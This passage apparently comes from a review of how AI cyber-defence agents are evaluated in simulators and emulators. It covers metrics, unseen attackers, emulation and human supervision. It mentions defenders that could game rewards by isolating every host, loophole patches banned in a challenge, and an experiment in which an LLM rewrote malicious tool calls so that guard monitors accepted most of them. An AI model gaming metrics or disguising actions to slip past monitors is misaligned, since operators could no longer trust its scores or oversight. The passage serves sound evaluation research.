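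More importantly, the study did not report disruption separately. The shared reward penalises isolating a clean host, but the paper does not give the defenders' returns, the number of hosts they isolated or how many of those were clean. Isolation was permanent, so a defender that isolated one host per step could disconnect the whole 15-host network by step 15 and still get excellent results in the table. Nothing suggests that the language models did this, but the published measures are not enough to rule it out. Plotting the attacker's final-action rate against the number of clean hosts isolated would show whether the defenders with better security also disrupted users more.

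### Attackers and networks the defender has not met

The Cyberwheel attacker followed the same script on all three networks. Hicks and colleagues warn that defenders trained only against fixed attackers are likely to fail against different ones. They recommend using attackers that act partly at random, switch strategy or adapt to the defender, and suggest training attackers and defenders against each other where possible.

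A modest change in the attacker's behaviour can greatly increase a defender's losses. Rice and colleagues wrote a new CAGE 4 attacker that has the same actions as the standard one but chooses them with different probabilities. The new attacker gains full control of hosts sooner, returns more often to hosts it already controls and spends more time doing damage there. Against it, KEEP's average loss rose from 187 to 1,116 points, and H-MARL Expert's rose from 136 to 843.

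Some of that increase would occur with any defender, because the new attacker attempts more damage. To find out how much comes from unfamiliarity, the researchers could train another defender against the new attacker and compare the results. If that defender also lost about 1,100 points, the increase would be due to the attacker being harder to stop, rather than to unfamiliarity.

Yan and colleagues ran a cleaner test that changed how an attack looked but kept the task the same. They asked a language model to rewrite the final tool calls in 46 malicious episodes to make them less conspicuous. One guard accepted one of the 46 malicious calls before the rewrite and 37 after it. ToolShield accepted five before and ten after. Separate test results for each attacker are therefore more informative than an average over all of them, which could hide a failure like the first guard's.

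Tests on new networks need to distinguish between retraining a defender for each network and transferring a trained defender without retraining. The Cyberwheel study shows how well its training method works on larger networks, but not how a trained defender would perform after an operator adds a subnet. Some defenders cannot be tested on a changed network because, as Hicks and colleagues explain, simulators usually combine the data from every host into one long list, whose length changes with the network. They suggest describing each host separately and using a type of neural network that can handle any number of hosts.

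If the simulator makes attacker and defender take turns, the guidance also recommends testing how sensitive the defender is to the order of play. In the Yawning Titan results on 50-node networks, defenders that were almost perfect under a fixed order often failed under a random one.

### Emulation and human review

Emulation runs real operating systems and software on virtual machines, so it can expose mistakes that every test in a simulator would miss. Hicks and colleagues advise designers to check that observations, available actions, changes of state and rewards in the simulator match those from real or emulated systems. They cite NASimEmu, whose simulator and emulator share one interface, as an example of good practice. A tester could replay the same sequence of attacks and responses in a simulator and an emulator and record where the results differ. If restoring a machine takes one step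 in the simulator but 20 minutes in emulation, the simulator's disruption figures are wrong, even if the defender chooses the same actions in both.

They also warn against "magic" observations, facts that the simulator gives the defender but no monitoring tool could supply, such as a list of compromised hosts. A defender that relies on them may score very well but be unusable on a real network. An evaluator can test for this by replacing these facts with realistic alerts and measuring how far performance falls.

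Measures for emulated networks have to record when events happened as well as how the exercise ended. *BlueSTAR* (2026), which proposes a measure for live cyber ranges (networks built for security exercises), notes that a pass-or-fail check of the final state cannot distinguish a defender that stops the attacker immediately from one that waits ten minutes, or a precise response from isolating every host. Its measure tracks the access an attacker holds and adds a penalty of 1 for each isolated host and 0.3 for a restart. The weights on confidentiality, integrity and availability depend on the scenario. Availability is critical for a power grid, while confidentiality matters most when the attacker is stealing files. Sweeping the weights is as useful on a live range as in a simulator.

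For system-level results, Hicks and colleagues recommend recording which hosts the attacker hits, how often and with what kind of attack, and where and how the defender responds. An experienced analyst can look through these records for behaviour that no measure was designed to detect, such as repeatedly restoring the same server while ignoring the workstation from which the attacker keeps returning.

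The AI Cyber Challenge backed up its score with human review. Its organisers admitted that they could not rule out loopholes and reserved the right to audit submissions and disqualify teams. For example, they prohibited in advance a patch that deletes every instruction that frees memory in order to fix a bug in how the program frees it.

Reviewers can also disagree, so an evaluation should report how often they do. Yan and colleagues had two people independently check 1,753 pairs of test cases, and the two reviewers agreed on whether to keep a pair 94.7 per cent of the time. The researchers corrected and rechecked flagged cases and left out any that remained in dispute. The same method would work for a sample of a defender's isolations, provided the reviewers saw only the evidence available when the defender acted.

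Human supervision during an incident is harder to test. Rice and colleagues built their CAGE 4 tools to measure what a supervisor adds to a trained defender, starting with a scripted rule that sometimes overrides the defender. The simulator ignores commands sent to a busy agent. Holding each command until the agent was free improved the average score by 25 points for KEEP and 28 for H-MARL Expert, and by 173 and 316 against the more damaging attacker. Three apparent effects of supervision shrank or disappeared after this change. A trial with human supervisors would need the same precaution, because otherwise researchers might blame the supervisors' judgement when the simulator had ignored their commands.
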